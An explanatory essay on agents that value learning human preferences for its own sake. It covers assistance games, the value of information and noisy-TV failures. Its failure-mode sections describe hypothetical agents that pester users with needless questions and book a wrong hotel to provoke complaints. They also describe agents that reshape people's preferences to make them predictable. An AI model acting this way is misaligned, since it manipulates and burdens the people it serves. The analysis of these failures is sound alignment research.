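# Failure modes of agents that value learning about human preferences for its own sake

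## Learning what people want, as a means and as an end

An AI assistant seldom knows exactly what its user wants. It can guess, or it can find out by asking or by offering two drafts and seeing which one the user keeps. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have mostly favoured assistants that find out, because an assistant that checks is less likely to pursue the wrong thing with confidence. Such an assistant can be designed to learn about people either because learning helps it serve them or because its reward measures the learning itself. The two designs behave alike at first but later diverge.

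Suppose a user types "book me a hotel for the conference" without saying whether she cares more about price or comfort. One assistant is scored on how well the booking suits her, and another on how much it learns about her tastes. Both ask which she prefers, so a transcript that ended here would not be enough to distinguish them. Before she replies, every hotel in town but one fills up. The assistant scored on the booking reserves the last room and stops asking, because her answer could no longer change what it should do. The assistant scored on learning asks again, because it would still learn as much from her answer as before.

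An agent's *belief* is its probability distribution over what the person might prefer, such as 50% cheap and 50% comfortable. A *query* is any action the agent takes to seek evidence about those preferences. Most queries are questions, but others offer the person a choice. For instance, the robot in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) shows a user two trajectories in the same environment, treats the answer as an observation, and updates its belief at every step.

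*Entropy* measures how uncertain a belief is. In bits, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility. The assistant's 50–50 belief about the hotel has an entropy of one bit, the same as a fair coin toss. If past bookings made "cheap" 90% likely, the entropy would be about 0.47 bits, and at certainty it would be zero. The *information gain* of a query is how much the agent expects the answer to reduce entropy. For the 50–50 belief, this is one bit if the user's reply will settle the matter.

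*Reward* is the number that training pushes an agent to increase. Usually it depends on what happens in the world, such as whether the room suits. An *intrinsic reward* depends on something inside the agent, such as how far its belief has just narrowed, and engineers often add one so that an agent will explore when the task itself seldom pays. An intrinsic reward for learning about a person's preferences is an *information bonus*. In its simplest form the agent receives, at each step,

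task reward + β × (entropy before − entropy after),

where β sets how much task value one bit is worth. With β at zero, only the booking counts. Without the task reward, only the learning does.

The older philosophical term is intrinsic value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes as the value a thing has "for its own sake". Writers on AI more often say *terminal* value, and they call *instrumental* whatever an agent wants for the sake of something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of someone who wants chocolate, so wants to drive to the supermarket, so wants the car keys. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, that person no longer has a reason to want the keys. Similarly, an agent that asked the question about the hotel only for the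 sake of the booking no longer has a reason to want the answer. That agent's learning is *instrumental inquiry*, while an agent that still values the answer is engaged in *terminal inquiry*.

The distinction between means and ends fits real systems only roughly. The Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value* entry equates an AI's terminal value with maximizing its reward or utility function, but cautions that the concept does not usefully apply to every AI. A designer may add an information bonus only as a means of getting training started, yet the bonus is still an end in the objective that the agent optimizes. A trained network also does not necessarily adopt the objective that its training rewarded. The reward function alone therefore cannot establish whether a system values inquiry terminally; someone has to observe how the system behaves when the answers no longer serve its other goals.

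### The assistance game

The best-known formal model of an assistant that learns what people want as a means of helping them is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets it out under the name in its title. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, works out from a person's behaviour what reward that person is pursuing. If a robot adopts that reward as its own, then after learning from people's morning behaviour that coffee is rewarding, it will try to get coffee for itself. To avoid this, the paper gives the robot one fixed objective, which is to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The robot gets better at pursuing this objective as it learns.

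The game has two players, a human and a robot. A parameter θ encodes what the human wants. Only the human observes θ, but both players know its prior distribution. At every step both players act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world, the two actions and the human's true preferences. Each tries to maximize the expected sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted. In the coffee case, the human might show the robot where she keeps the spare supplies, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, without having been programmed to ask.

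In the assistance game, the reward does not depend on the robot's belief about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally while attending only to the current state and this belief, so the belief is important for choosing actions, but a sharper belief does not by itself increase the reward. They note that the shared reward gives the human reason to teach and the robot reason to learn "without explicitly encoding these as objectives of the actors". They contrast this with research on optimal teaching, where efficient learning is the objective rather than a property of good play. An information bonus makes the reward depend directly on the robot's belief.

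In one of their examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values a paperclip at θ, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The mixed batch is always worth 50. Ninety paperclips are worth 90θ, so they beat the mixed batch when the robot's average estimate of θ exceeds 5/9, and ninety staples beat it when the estimate falls below 4/9. Once the robot knows that θ is above 5/9, learning more about θ cannot change what it should make. With an information bonus it would keep asking anyway, because it does not know whether θ is 0.6 or 0.9, and every question that halves the remaining range yields another bit.

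Players in the same game who value information only as a means will still give up some reward for it whenever it brings them more reward in return. Suppose θ is 0.52. Acting alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. A robot that starts with no idea of θ and reads this as ordinary expert behaviour concludes that she favours paperclips and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot takes that as a sign that she is nearly indifferent, it makes the mixed batch, worth 50. She gives up 0.04, and the robot's output is worth 3.2 more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that behaving optimally as if no robot were there is often a poor way to teach one.

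In small simulated worlds, agents can learn to ask questions from a task reward alone. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two agents together to collect one class of object on a grid and avoid another. Only the "principal", a stand-in for a human, knew which class to collect. Both agents received +1 for a right object and −1 for a wrong one, with no reward for learning. When each could see only one cell around itself, the assistant learned to follow the principal until a move revealed the right class, then collect objects on its own. Another experiment had a single object and a penalty of 0.1 for each move the principal made. The assistant already knew the class half the time, so the principal would often have wasted moves by volunteering it. The assistant learned to step into the principal's view when it was unsure, and the principal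 answered by moving one step closer if the object was worth collecting. This experiment had only eight possible tasks, which were used for both training and testing. In a larger version with ten human participants, the average score rose from 3.8 alone to 4.2 with the assistant, although the assistant mistook the target in 12% of games.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to Minecraft, the block-building video game, where the hidden goal is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures. With a simulated builder, their assistant cut the builder's actions from about 200 to 158 and built 27% of the goal itself. Human players also needed significantly fewer actions. The assistant learns largely by watching. If a player breaks a block because the assistant has built the walls too high, it infers the right height and removes the other extra blocks. Laidlaw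 and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their replies. They argue that training a model to produce a single highly rated reply discourages it from asking clarifying questions. If so, a designer might be tempted to reward questions directly.

In recent theory, the task reward is the only reward, so learning about a person's preferences matters only through its effect on that reward. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the person's preferences change from round to round. It compares the total reward earned by the person and the assistant with a fixed share of what the best pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. Its algorithms close any shortfall over time when that share is 1 − 1/e, about 63%. The paper also proves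 that no efficient algorithm can do so for a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

### From satisfying preferences to learning them

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped devise the game, brought the idea to general readers in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He restates its three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as it can, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Learning follows from these principles, though none of them makes it a goal.

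Summaries easily lose the distinction between learning preferences as a means and as an end. An article about Russell's work in Quanta Magazine lists his principles accurately, but introduces them by describing machines that seek to satisfy human preferences and then saying that "their only goal should be to learn more about what our preferences are". Later, paraphrasing the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, it describes Russell's approach as one where AI systems "aim to reduce their own uncertainty about human preferences". These descriptions do little harm in journalism, and a robot in an assistance game does often work to reduce its uncertainty, but as a specification they describe a different machine. An engineer who took "only goal" literally would reward reductions in uncertainty and leave the hotel out of the reward.

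In the article's worked example, learning what a person wants is only a means. Robbie the robot is considering an expensive hotel room for Harriet, which might be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, and +10 on average. Booking nothing is worth 0. If Robbie asks first, Harriet can veto the bad cases, and the average rises above +10. (If every value in the range is equally likely, it rises to +18, because there is a 60% chance that she says yes and an average of +30 when she does.) Robbie's only reason to ask is that improvement, which decision theorists call the expected value of information. If he couldn't reach Harriet, he would have no reason to ask. Russell makes the general point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that an agent can average over its uncertainty and act as though it had one definite objective when no further evidence can arrive.

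A milder version of the slip has appeared in robotics. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) observes that existing methods tried to pick the question whose answer the robot was least sure of, without considering how hard the person would find it. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) raises a different objection. Many settings of a reward function's parameters produce the same behaviour, so a robot that tries to pin down the parameters often asks questions that do little to help with the task. The paper proposes learning only the differences in reward that affect behaviour. Choosing questions for their information is much milder than valuing information above the task, but gaining information and doing the task still diverge where the paperclip example suggests they would.

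### What can go wrong

Valuing learning as an end can lead to four failures. The article in Quanta Magazine ends by mentioning two of them, AI systems "stuck forever asking questions" or "waiting in the off position, too uncertain to help".

The most obvious failure mode is endless querying, in which the agent keeps asking questions after it knows enough to act, because there is still information to gain. If the bonus rewards surprise, meaning answers the agent failed to predict, the agent can keep earning it without learning anything, because random answers stay surprising. In the same way, a television showing static can keep a curious learning agent watching.

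An agent with an information bonus may become paralyzed, failing to act at all, because acting would end the conversation or because it requires more certainty than anyone could supply. Uncertainty can cause similar inaction without any bonus. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a Minecraft assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, it ended up building almost nothing. They think its early guesses about the hidden structure were mostly wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to do little. Inaction is therefore weak evidence that an assistant values learning for its own sake.

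Whether an agent is pestering someone depends on how much time and patience its questions take to answer. An agent rewarded for the bits of information it gains, with no penalty for the burden on the person, will take up an hour of someone's afternoon to learn a trivial fact. An agent can pester someone even if all its questions are relevant and it eventually stops asking.

The remaining failure is provoking new responses. Once the agent knows a person's habits, it has little left to learn by observing her, but it can create more to learn by changing her situation. For example, it might book the wrong hotel to see what she complains about. The bad booking would lower its score, but a large enough bonus for information would outweigh that loss.

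An agent can also be pulled in the opposite direction, because it can become certain about a person by making her simpler as well as by studying her. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that the algorithms behind social media feeds, in pursuit of clicks over the long run, learn to make people "more predictable in their clicking behaviour". He cites a magazine article that he co-wrote as support, and suggests only that the effect may add to polarization. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) extends the worry to assistants, which might gradually change a person's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. An information bonus can push an agent in either direction, depending on its form. If it rewards each bit learned, the agent gains from a person who keeps giving it something new to learn, whereas if it rewards low remaining entropy, the agent gains from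 a person who gives it nothing new to learn.

An agent that learns about preferences only in order to satisfy them still has an incentive to make them easier to satisfy, since doing so increases its reward. The formal results mostly avoid this problem by assumption. In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined, θ, which represents the person's preferences, never changes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ change but fix the whole sequence before play begins, so the assistant cannot influence it. They prove that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally when later preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

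## What a question is worth to a decision and what it is worth as knowledge

Robbie asked Harriet about the expensive hotel room because of the *expected value of information*, which is how much he could expect his decision to improve if he heard her answer first. An agent can calculate this value for any query.

Suppose an assistant must buy a user a ticket to another city and doesn't know whether she would rather take the train or fly. It estimates a probability of 0.7 that she prefers the train. The right ticket is worth 10 to her and the wrong one nothing. If the assistant buys without asking, it should choose the train, which is worth 7 on average. If it asks, and she always answers correctly, it buys the ticket she names and she gets 10, so her answer is worth 3. Answering also takes some of her time and attention. If the designers count that as a loss of 1, asking first leaves her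 with 9 instead of an average of 7.

For the general formula, let U(a, θ) be the value of action a to a person with preferences θ, and let p(θ) be the agent's belief. An agent that acts at once can expect

V(now) = max_a Σ_θ p(θ) U(a, θ).

That is, it averages each action's value over everything the person might want, then takes the action with the highest average. If it first asks a question and hears the answer y, its belief changes to p(θ | y), and it takes whichever action is best under the new belief. It can't know in advance which answer it will hear, so it averages over the answers too:

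V(ask) = Σ_y p(y) max_a Σ_θ p(θ | y) U(a, θ).

The expected value of information is V(ask) − V(now), which is 10 − 7 = 3 for the ticket. An agent that treats inquiry purely as a means asks only when this difference exceeds the value lost by asking.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea, which they credit to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966), to assistants built on language models. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, predicts how she would answer each candidate question, and re-estimates the probabilities after each imagined answer. It subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value, asks the question with the highest result, and acts once no result is positive. Across four kinds of task and a range of penalties, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives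 included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The result supports the formula as a rule for when to stop asking, but the experiments didn't test an information bonus.

### Free evidence and Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it decides. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a bettor should estimate a horse's chance of winning from all the evidence he has rather than from the jockey's name alone, if both calculations are correct. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs Good's answer and finds earlier versions of it in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

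The ticket example shows how the proof works. Each cell below is the probability of an answer multiplied by the value of a ticket when that answer is true.

| | Her answer is "train" | Her answer is "flight" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the train ticket | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 7 |
| Buy the plane ticket | 0.7 × 0 = 0 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 3 |

An agent that decides before asking must choose one row, and the better row totals 7. If it asks first, it can take the best cell in each column, for a total of 10. It could still take every cell from the same row, so asking can't lower its total. The same argument works for any number of actions and answers. The two totals are equal only when a single row has the best cell in every column, which happens when the agent would do the same thing whatever it heard.

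The proof depends on several assumptions that Skyrms makes explicit in *The Value of Knowledge*. The agent has to be certain that it will update its belief by Bayes's rule and then choose the best action. The evidence has to be free, and gathering it must not change the situation. Skyrms illustrates this last condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it. Asking a question can also change the situation. If an assistant choosing a surprise present asks the user which of two things she would like, its choice will be better informed, but the present will no longer be a surprise.

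Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a similar case, in which someone would rather read a crime novel than a biography until a plot summary reveals the villain. It also describes a stranger case, in which looking does harm only because of what it reveals about the person who looks. A man can look out of the window at the weather before choosing between a black box and a white box. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she foresaw that he would look, and $2 in the white box if she foresaw that he wouldn't. He thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If he doesn't look, he takes the white box, for an expected $1. If he looks, he becomes confident that she foresaw it and takes the black box, which by his present estimate is worth only 50 cents. He does better not to look, even though looking is free and can't change what is in the boxes.

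Skyrms shows that the theorem also fails for agents that follow evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the news of having taken it would be. Such an agent may refuse a free look because accepting one would be bad news. The theorem does hold for uncertain evidence, though. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to observations that shift an agent's probabilities without making any proposition certain, such as a vague or half-heard reply.

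When these conditions hold, an agent with no information bonus already has reason to ask any free question that might improve its decision. If it calculates the value of its questions correctly, a bonus can't improve its choice of questions. It can only lead the agent to ask questions that can't affect its decision, give up more for answers than they are worth, or ask when asking does harm.

### Measuring knowledge in bits

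Skyrms opens his paper by asking why it is better to know something than nothing, and allows that perhaps "knowledge is an end in itself" before turning to its use in decisions. Someone who wanted knowledge as an end would need a way to measure it other than by its use in decisions. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, adapted one from Claude Shannon's theory of communication for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, report that statisticians now use Lindley's measure widely, including to design experiments.

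Lindley's measure is the information gain, also known as the mutual information between the person's preferences and the answer:

I(θ; y) = H(θ) − Σ_y p(y) H(θ | y).

The first term is the entropy of the agent's belief before it asks, and the second is the average entropy after it hears the answer. If the user's answer settles whether she wants the train or the flight, the second term is zero, and the gain is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3, or about 0.88 bit.

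The same quantity can be computed from the answers instead, as

I(θ; y) = H(y) − Σ_θ p(θ) H(y | θ).

A question's expected information gain is how uncertain the agent is about what the person will say, minus how uncertain it would still be if it knew her preferences. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, use this measure to choose which questions to ask someone designing a reward function. They point out that with the first term alone, the agent would favour questions whose answers are noisy. Subtracting the second term removes the uncertainty that comes from noise in the person's replies.

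Neither version of the formula contains U. If the right ticket were worth 1 to the user instead of 10, her answer would be worth 0.3 to the decision and asking would no longer be worthwhile, but the answer would still carry 0.88 bits. *Information in Games and Decision-Making* (2007) observes that *information* means different things in the two fields. In information theory it is a number that describes how much one variable helps to encode or predict another, while in decision theory it is closer to what someone knows about the state of the world.

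Two tests by Dong and colleagues show how much the stakes matter. In one, the assistant had to identify an animal from a list of 100, for a reward of 1. In the other, it had to identify a patient's illness from a list of 15, for a reward of 10. If every candidate on a list is equally likely, learning the animal yields 6.6 bits of information and learning the illness yields 3.9. But compared with guessing at random, knowing the animal raises the expected reward by only 0.99, from 0.01 to 1, while knowing the illness raises it by 9.33, from 0.67 to 10. An agent that could learn only one of the two answers, and chose the one that yielded more bits, would ask about the animal.

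Bits and decision value are somewhat related. An answer that carries no information doesn't change the agent's belief, so it can't change the decision and is worth nothing. In the ticket example, the two rise and fall together. If the user were equally likely to want either ticket, her answer would carry 1 bit and be worth 5. If she were 90% likely to want the train, it would carry 0.47 bit and be worth 1. Bits track value in these cases because the agent's only uncertainty is about which ticket to buy. A designer who looked only at such cases might reasonably conclude that bits are a good substitute for value in general.

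### Ten more questions

Suppose the assistant can also ask ten yes/no questions about the user's tastes that have nothing to do with the trip, such as whether she prefers tea to coffee. The assistant considers yes and no equally likely for each question, and no answer helps it predict another. Each answer therefore gives it 1 bit of information and costs her 1. None of the answers can change which ticket is best, so each is worth 0 to the decision.

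Ranked by bits, all ten come ahead of the question about the ticket, which would yield only 0.88 bits. If the assistant had time for only ten questions and chose the most informative ones, it would never ask about the ticket. It would then guess and buy the train ticket, and the user would get an average of 7 − 10 = −3.

Adding an information bonus to the task reward is less crude than ranking questions by bits, because the agent is still rewarded for getting the right ticket. With a bonus of 1.5 per bit, the ticket question brings the agent 3 for the better decision and 1.32 for the information, less the cost of 1, for a total of 3.32. Each irrelevant question brings it 1.5 less the cost of 1, or 0.5, so it asks those as well. The user gets the right ticket, worth 10, but answers eleven questions at a cost of 11, for a net result of −1. She would have netted 9 with an agent that treats inquiry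 as a means and asks one question, and 7 with an assistant that bought the train ticket without asking anything.

The agent with the bonus is right, by its own standard, to ask all eleven questions. Doing so earns a total reward of −1 + 1.5 × 10.88, or about 15.3, whereas asking only about the ticket would have earned 10.3. If training works as the designer intends, it will push the agent towards asking all eleven.

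To find the size of bonus at which this begins, suppose a question carries I bits, improves the decision by v, and costs c. With a bonus of β per bit, asking it brings the agent v + βI − c, so the agent asks when

β > (c − v) / I.

For an irrelevant question v is zero, so the agent asks it once the bonus per bit exceeds the cost per bit, or β > c / I. In the example that threshold is exactly 1. At a bonus of 0.99 the agent asks only about the ticket and the user nets 9, and at 1.01 it asks everything and she nets −1. A designer who tested the assistant with a bonus of 0.9 would see the same behavior as with no bonus. With a more realistic mixture of questions, the harm would grow in steps as the bonus passed each question's threshold.

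The threshold depends on the question. A question with sixteen equally likely answers carries 4 bits, and if answering it takes no more effort than answering a yes/no question, a bonus of just over 0.25 is enough to make the agent ask it. If the agent is already 90% sure of the answer to a yes/no question, the bonus has to exceed 2.1. The first irrelevant questions the user hears will therefore be those whose answers are hardest for the agent to guess, relative to the effort of answering them. If the reward leaves out the user's effort, c is zero and any positive bonus will make the agent ask all ten.

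The same inequality applies to questions that are relevant but not worth asking. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the user wants the train. Asking could improve the decision by only 0.5, which is less than the cost of asking, so an agent without a bonus would buy the ticket. The answer carries 0.29 bit, so an agent with a bonus above about 1.75 would ask anyway. A reviewer would find this unnecessary question much harder to spot than one about tea, because it concerns the ticket.

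Whether a fact is relevant depends on which decisions lie ahead. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of Alice, who adjusts the reward function of a flight-booking agent until it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants. She forgets to mention overnight flights, which she would pay $3 to avoid. This omission doesn't affect the current booking, because the agent has already found the right flight, but the next time it buys a cheaper overnight one. Their method would have asked Alice to choose between two reward functions, one that picks a $6 overnight flight and one that picks an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants now, but her choice would have shown that she dislikes flying overnight.

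This is a good reason to ask about more than the decision at hand, and the expected value of information can take it into account. If the designer lets U cover later bookings as well as the present one, the question about overnight flights has a positive value. But the designer then has to say roughly what the later decisions will be. Where that is impossible, information gain may be a usable substitute, and some algorithms count only the information that could change an action. Mindermann and colleagues chose questions by information gain but judged the results mainly by *regret*, the value lost through worse choices, in situations the agent had not met before. They reported the entropy of the agent's belief separately.

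### Answers that are sometimes wrong

People sometimes misread questions or press the wrong button. Suppose that the user's reply about the ticket is wrong 10% of the time, and that each error is independent of the others. The assistant changes its plan only if she replies "flight". There is a 27% chance that she says this and means it, so that switching gains 10, and a 7% chance that she says it by mistake, so that switching loses 10. On average the question is worth 2.7 − 0.7 = 2, down from 3 for a perfect answer, and it provides 0.46 bit of information. It is still worth asking, because asking lowers the payoff by only 1. Good's theorem is about averages, so an answer can still lead the agent to a worse choice than it would have made in ignorance, as happens here 7% of the time.

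Now suppose she replies "train". The assistant's confidence that she wants the train rises from 70% to about 95%. If it asks again and she says "train" a second time, its confidence rises above 99% and it buys the train ticket. If she says "flight", the two replies cancel out, its confidence falls back to 70%, and it still buys the train ticket. Neither reply changes the choice, so repeating the question is worth exactly 0 to the decision. It would still yield 0.11 bit, because either reply would change the assistant's confidence. At a cost of 1, an agent would need a bonus of about 9.5 per bit to repeat the question.

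If her first reply is "flight", asking again is worth 1.06, slightly more than it costs, and provides 0.36 bit of information. The assistant is then about 79% sure that she wants to fly, but a second reply of "train" would return it to being 70% sure that she wants the train, and it would change the booking. So an assistant that cares only about the booking would double-check a surprising answer and accept an expected one.

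Errors also make the irrelevant questions less attractive to an agent with a bonus. If the user's replies to those questions are also wrong 10% of the time, each reply carries 0.53 bit instead of 1, and the bonus needed for the agent to ask them rises from 1 to about 1.9. With the bonus of 1.5 that led to eleven questions, the agent would no longer ask any of the ten irrelevant ones, even though each would take as much of the user's attention as before and the facts are just as irrelevant.

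A question that is worth nothing alone can be worth something as part of a plan. After the first reply of "train", one reply of "flight" can't change the booking, but two in a row can. The assistant could ask again, and ask a third time only if the second reply was "flight". That plan improves the decision by 0.27 on average. It isn't worth following when each question carries a penalty of 1, but it would be if the penalty were 0.1. An agent that values questions one at a time would miss this plan. Dong and colleagues' method evaluates only one question ahead, so it would give the second question a value of zero and buy the ticket.

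## How random or uncertain answers can hold a learner's attention

When the user answered the ticket question wrongly 10% of the time, the question's information gain fell from 0.88 bits to 0.46. Her errors also made her replies slightly harder to predict, so the entropy of the reply, H(y), rose from 0.88 bits to 0.92. If she had answered by tossing a coin, H(y) would have been 1 bit and the information gain zero. An agent rewarded for unpredictable answers would therefore have received the most reward when her answers carried no information.

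*Surprise* measures how improbable an observation was under the agent's predictions. In bits, it is −log₂ p(y), where p(y) is the probability the agent assigned to observation y. An answer assigned a 50% chance has 1 bit of surprise, and one assigned a 99% chance has about 0.01 bits. Engineers often reward surprise, or the closely related *prediction error*, because it is easy to compute. The agent predicts what it will observe next and gets more reward the further off its prediction was. An agent usually predicts badly where it has learned little, so the reward encourages it to explore what is unfamiliar.

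Predictions can also be bad because the outcome is random. *Reducible uncertainty* is uncertainty that more evidence can remove, such as doubt about whether a coin is biased. *Irreducible uncertainty* is randomness that no evidence removes, such as how a fair coin will land. Prediction error includes both, so a television showing static can hold a curious agent's attention. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) credit the name *noisy-TV problem* to a 2018 paper by Burda and colleagues and cite Schmidhuber's 1991 work as an earlier treatment. The television is already on in one version of the problem, while in another the agent has a remote control and can turn it on at any time, much as an assistant can always ask another question.

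People give random answers for several reasons. An indifferent user picks at random because she has no preference to report, and asking again won't create one. A tired user has a preference but often misreports it, and would answer more accurately after rest. An undecided user may form a preference later, but no question can uncover it now. An agent rewarded for surprising answers has reason to keep questioning all three, and would get even more reward if it could make a decisive user erratic.

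### What four measures reward

Suppose an assistant repeatedly asks a user two questions. She always answers "train" to "train or plane?", but she doesn't care about "aisle or window?" and picks at random. For each question, the assistant starts with three equally likely hypotheses: she always gives the first answer, she always gives the second, or she picks at random.

If the assistant is rewarded for surprise, the first answer to each question gives it 1 bit of reward. As she keeps answering "train", the assistant comes to expect that answer and is less surprised each time, so twenty such answers give it 1.6 bits in total. Her answers to the seat question are random, so each one still gives about 1 bit, and twenty give 21.6 bits.

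Another approach is to train several predictors and reward the agent where their predictions differ. All of them soon predict "train", so the travel question no longer earns a reward. On the seat question, they eventually all give each answer a 50% chance, and that question stops earning a reward too. Until then, their predictions differ because each was trained on a different random sample of answers. A predictor trained on five answers, four of them "aisle", will give "aisle" an 80% chance, while another whose five answers include only two will give it 40%. Even after a hundred answers each, their estimates will typically be about five percentage points away from 50%.

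*Learning progress* rewards an agent for how much its predictor's error fell during the latest training. The assistant gets reward for asking the travel question only while the predictor is improving. The seat question brings no reward on average, because training can't raise the predictor's accuracy above 50%. But the assistant also gets no reward for discovering that the user doesn't care where she sits, because its predictions of her answers haven't improved. That discovery is useful, since it lets the assistant book whichever seat is cheaper.

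Information gain rewards learning. The first answer to either question provides 0.67 bit. If she says "aisle" and then "window", the assistant knows that she picks at random, so its entropy is zero and later answers bring no reward. Each question yields about 1.6 bits over twenty answers, which is all the uncertainty the assistant had about it at the start.

### Agents hooked on noise

Rewarding surprise is sound if nothing in the world is random. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explain why with the formula that a Bayesian agent uses to predict an observation e:

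ξ(e) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(e).

Each ν is a hypothesis about how the environment works, w_ν is the agent's confidence in it, and ν(e) is the probability of e under that hypothesis. The prediction can be uncertain because the agent's confidence is spread over several hypotheses, or because the hypotheses themselves involve chance. If every hypothesis is deterministic, ν(e) is always 0 or 1, and the only uncertainty comes from the agent's own ignorance. Any observation the agent thought improbable then rules out at least one hypothesis, so seeking surprise is the same as seeking knowledge.

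In 2011, the computer scientist Laurent Orseau defined agents of this kind, whose only goal was to see things they had thought improbable. He explained in an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), that the design worked only in deterministic environments. In other environments, the agent might mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

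Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replace surprise with information gain. They prove that their agent does not treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, show that both designs eventually learn enough to act as well as possible in deterministic computable environments. In random ones, noise distracts the surprise-seeker from working out which environment it is in. These results concern idealized agents that have far more computing power than any real machine and whose hypotheses include the true environment.

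Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built small approximations of these agents that run in a web browser. In a demonstration called "Hooked on noise", an agent starts in a 10-by-10 maze, beside a tile that emits random signals. The set of possible signals is so large that each one is less probable than anything the agent expects to find by exploring. Two of the agents seek surprise, meaning they get more reward for less probable observations. The "Shannon" agent receives −log ξ(e) and the "Square" agent receives −ξ(e), where ξ(e) is the probability the agent assigns to observation e. Both stopped exploring and watched the tile. The agent rewarded for information gain ignored the tile and explored the maze, because watching the tile didn't change the entropy of its belief.

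Aslanides designed that maze to trap the surprise-seekers, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. His ordinary maze is a fairer test. Its only source of randomness was one tile that dispensed a reward 75% of the time. After 200 steps, the information-gain agent had explored an average of 98.8% of the maze over 50 runs, compared with 86.9% for the Square agent and 72.7% for the Shannon agent. He attributes the Shannon agent's low result partly to a planning problem, since its reward has no upper limit and it pursued ever less likely events.

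When Aslanides instead told the agents that there was exactly one dispenser, both surprise-seekers explored about 66% of the maze. Once they found the dispenser, its payouts were the only thing they still couldn't predict, so they stayed beside it. They collected more reward there than an agent built to maximize reward. Aslanides could not explain why that agent did so badly, and considered a bug in his code unlikely. A designer who looked only at the reward would have thought the surprise-seekers were working as intended. Likewise, an assistant that keeps returning to a user because that user is hard to predict might look attentive if the user also needs help.

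### Choosing between identical options

*Volume removal* is a popular way to pick the trajectories that a robot asks a person to choose between. After the person gives an answer y, the robot multiplies the probability of each possible set of preferences θ by P(y | θ), the chance that a person with those preferences would have given that answer. The probabilities now add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. The robot asks the question that it expects to remove the most volume.

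Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question whose options are all identical gets the highest possible score. The argument takes four steps:

1. What remains after answer y is Σ_θ p(θ) P(y | θ). That is simply p(y), the probability that the robot gave to the answer in advance, so the answer removes 1 − p(y).
2. Averaged over the possible answers, the question removes Σ_y p(y)(1 − p(y)), which equals 1 − Σ_y p(y)².
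3. The probabilities p(y) add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. With K options the score can't exceed 1 − 1/K, which is one half for two options.
4. If the options are identical, the person picks each with probability 1/K whatever her preferences are, and the score reaches its maximum.

The robot learns nothing from her answer. The answer multiplies the probability of every θ by the same 1/K, so when the robot rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, it gets back the belief it started with. With two identical options, H(y) is 1 bit and H(y | θ) is also 1 bit for every θ, so the information gain is zero.

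A useful question can score no higher than this one. Suppose half the possible preferences would certainly lead her to choose the left-hand trajectory and the other half the right-hand one. Her answer would yield a full bit of information, but volume removal would again be one half, because the score depends only on p(y), as expected surprise does. The score, 1 − Σ p(y)², is 1 plus the average reward of the Square agent, so volume removal ranks questions by the same quantity that kept that agent beside the noisy tile.

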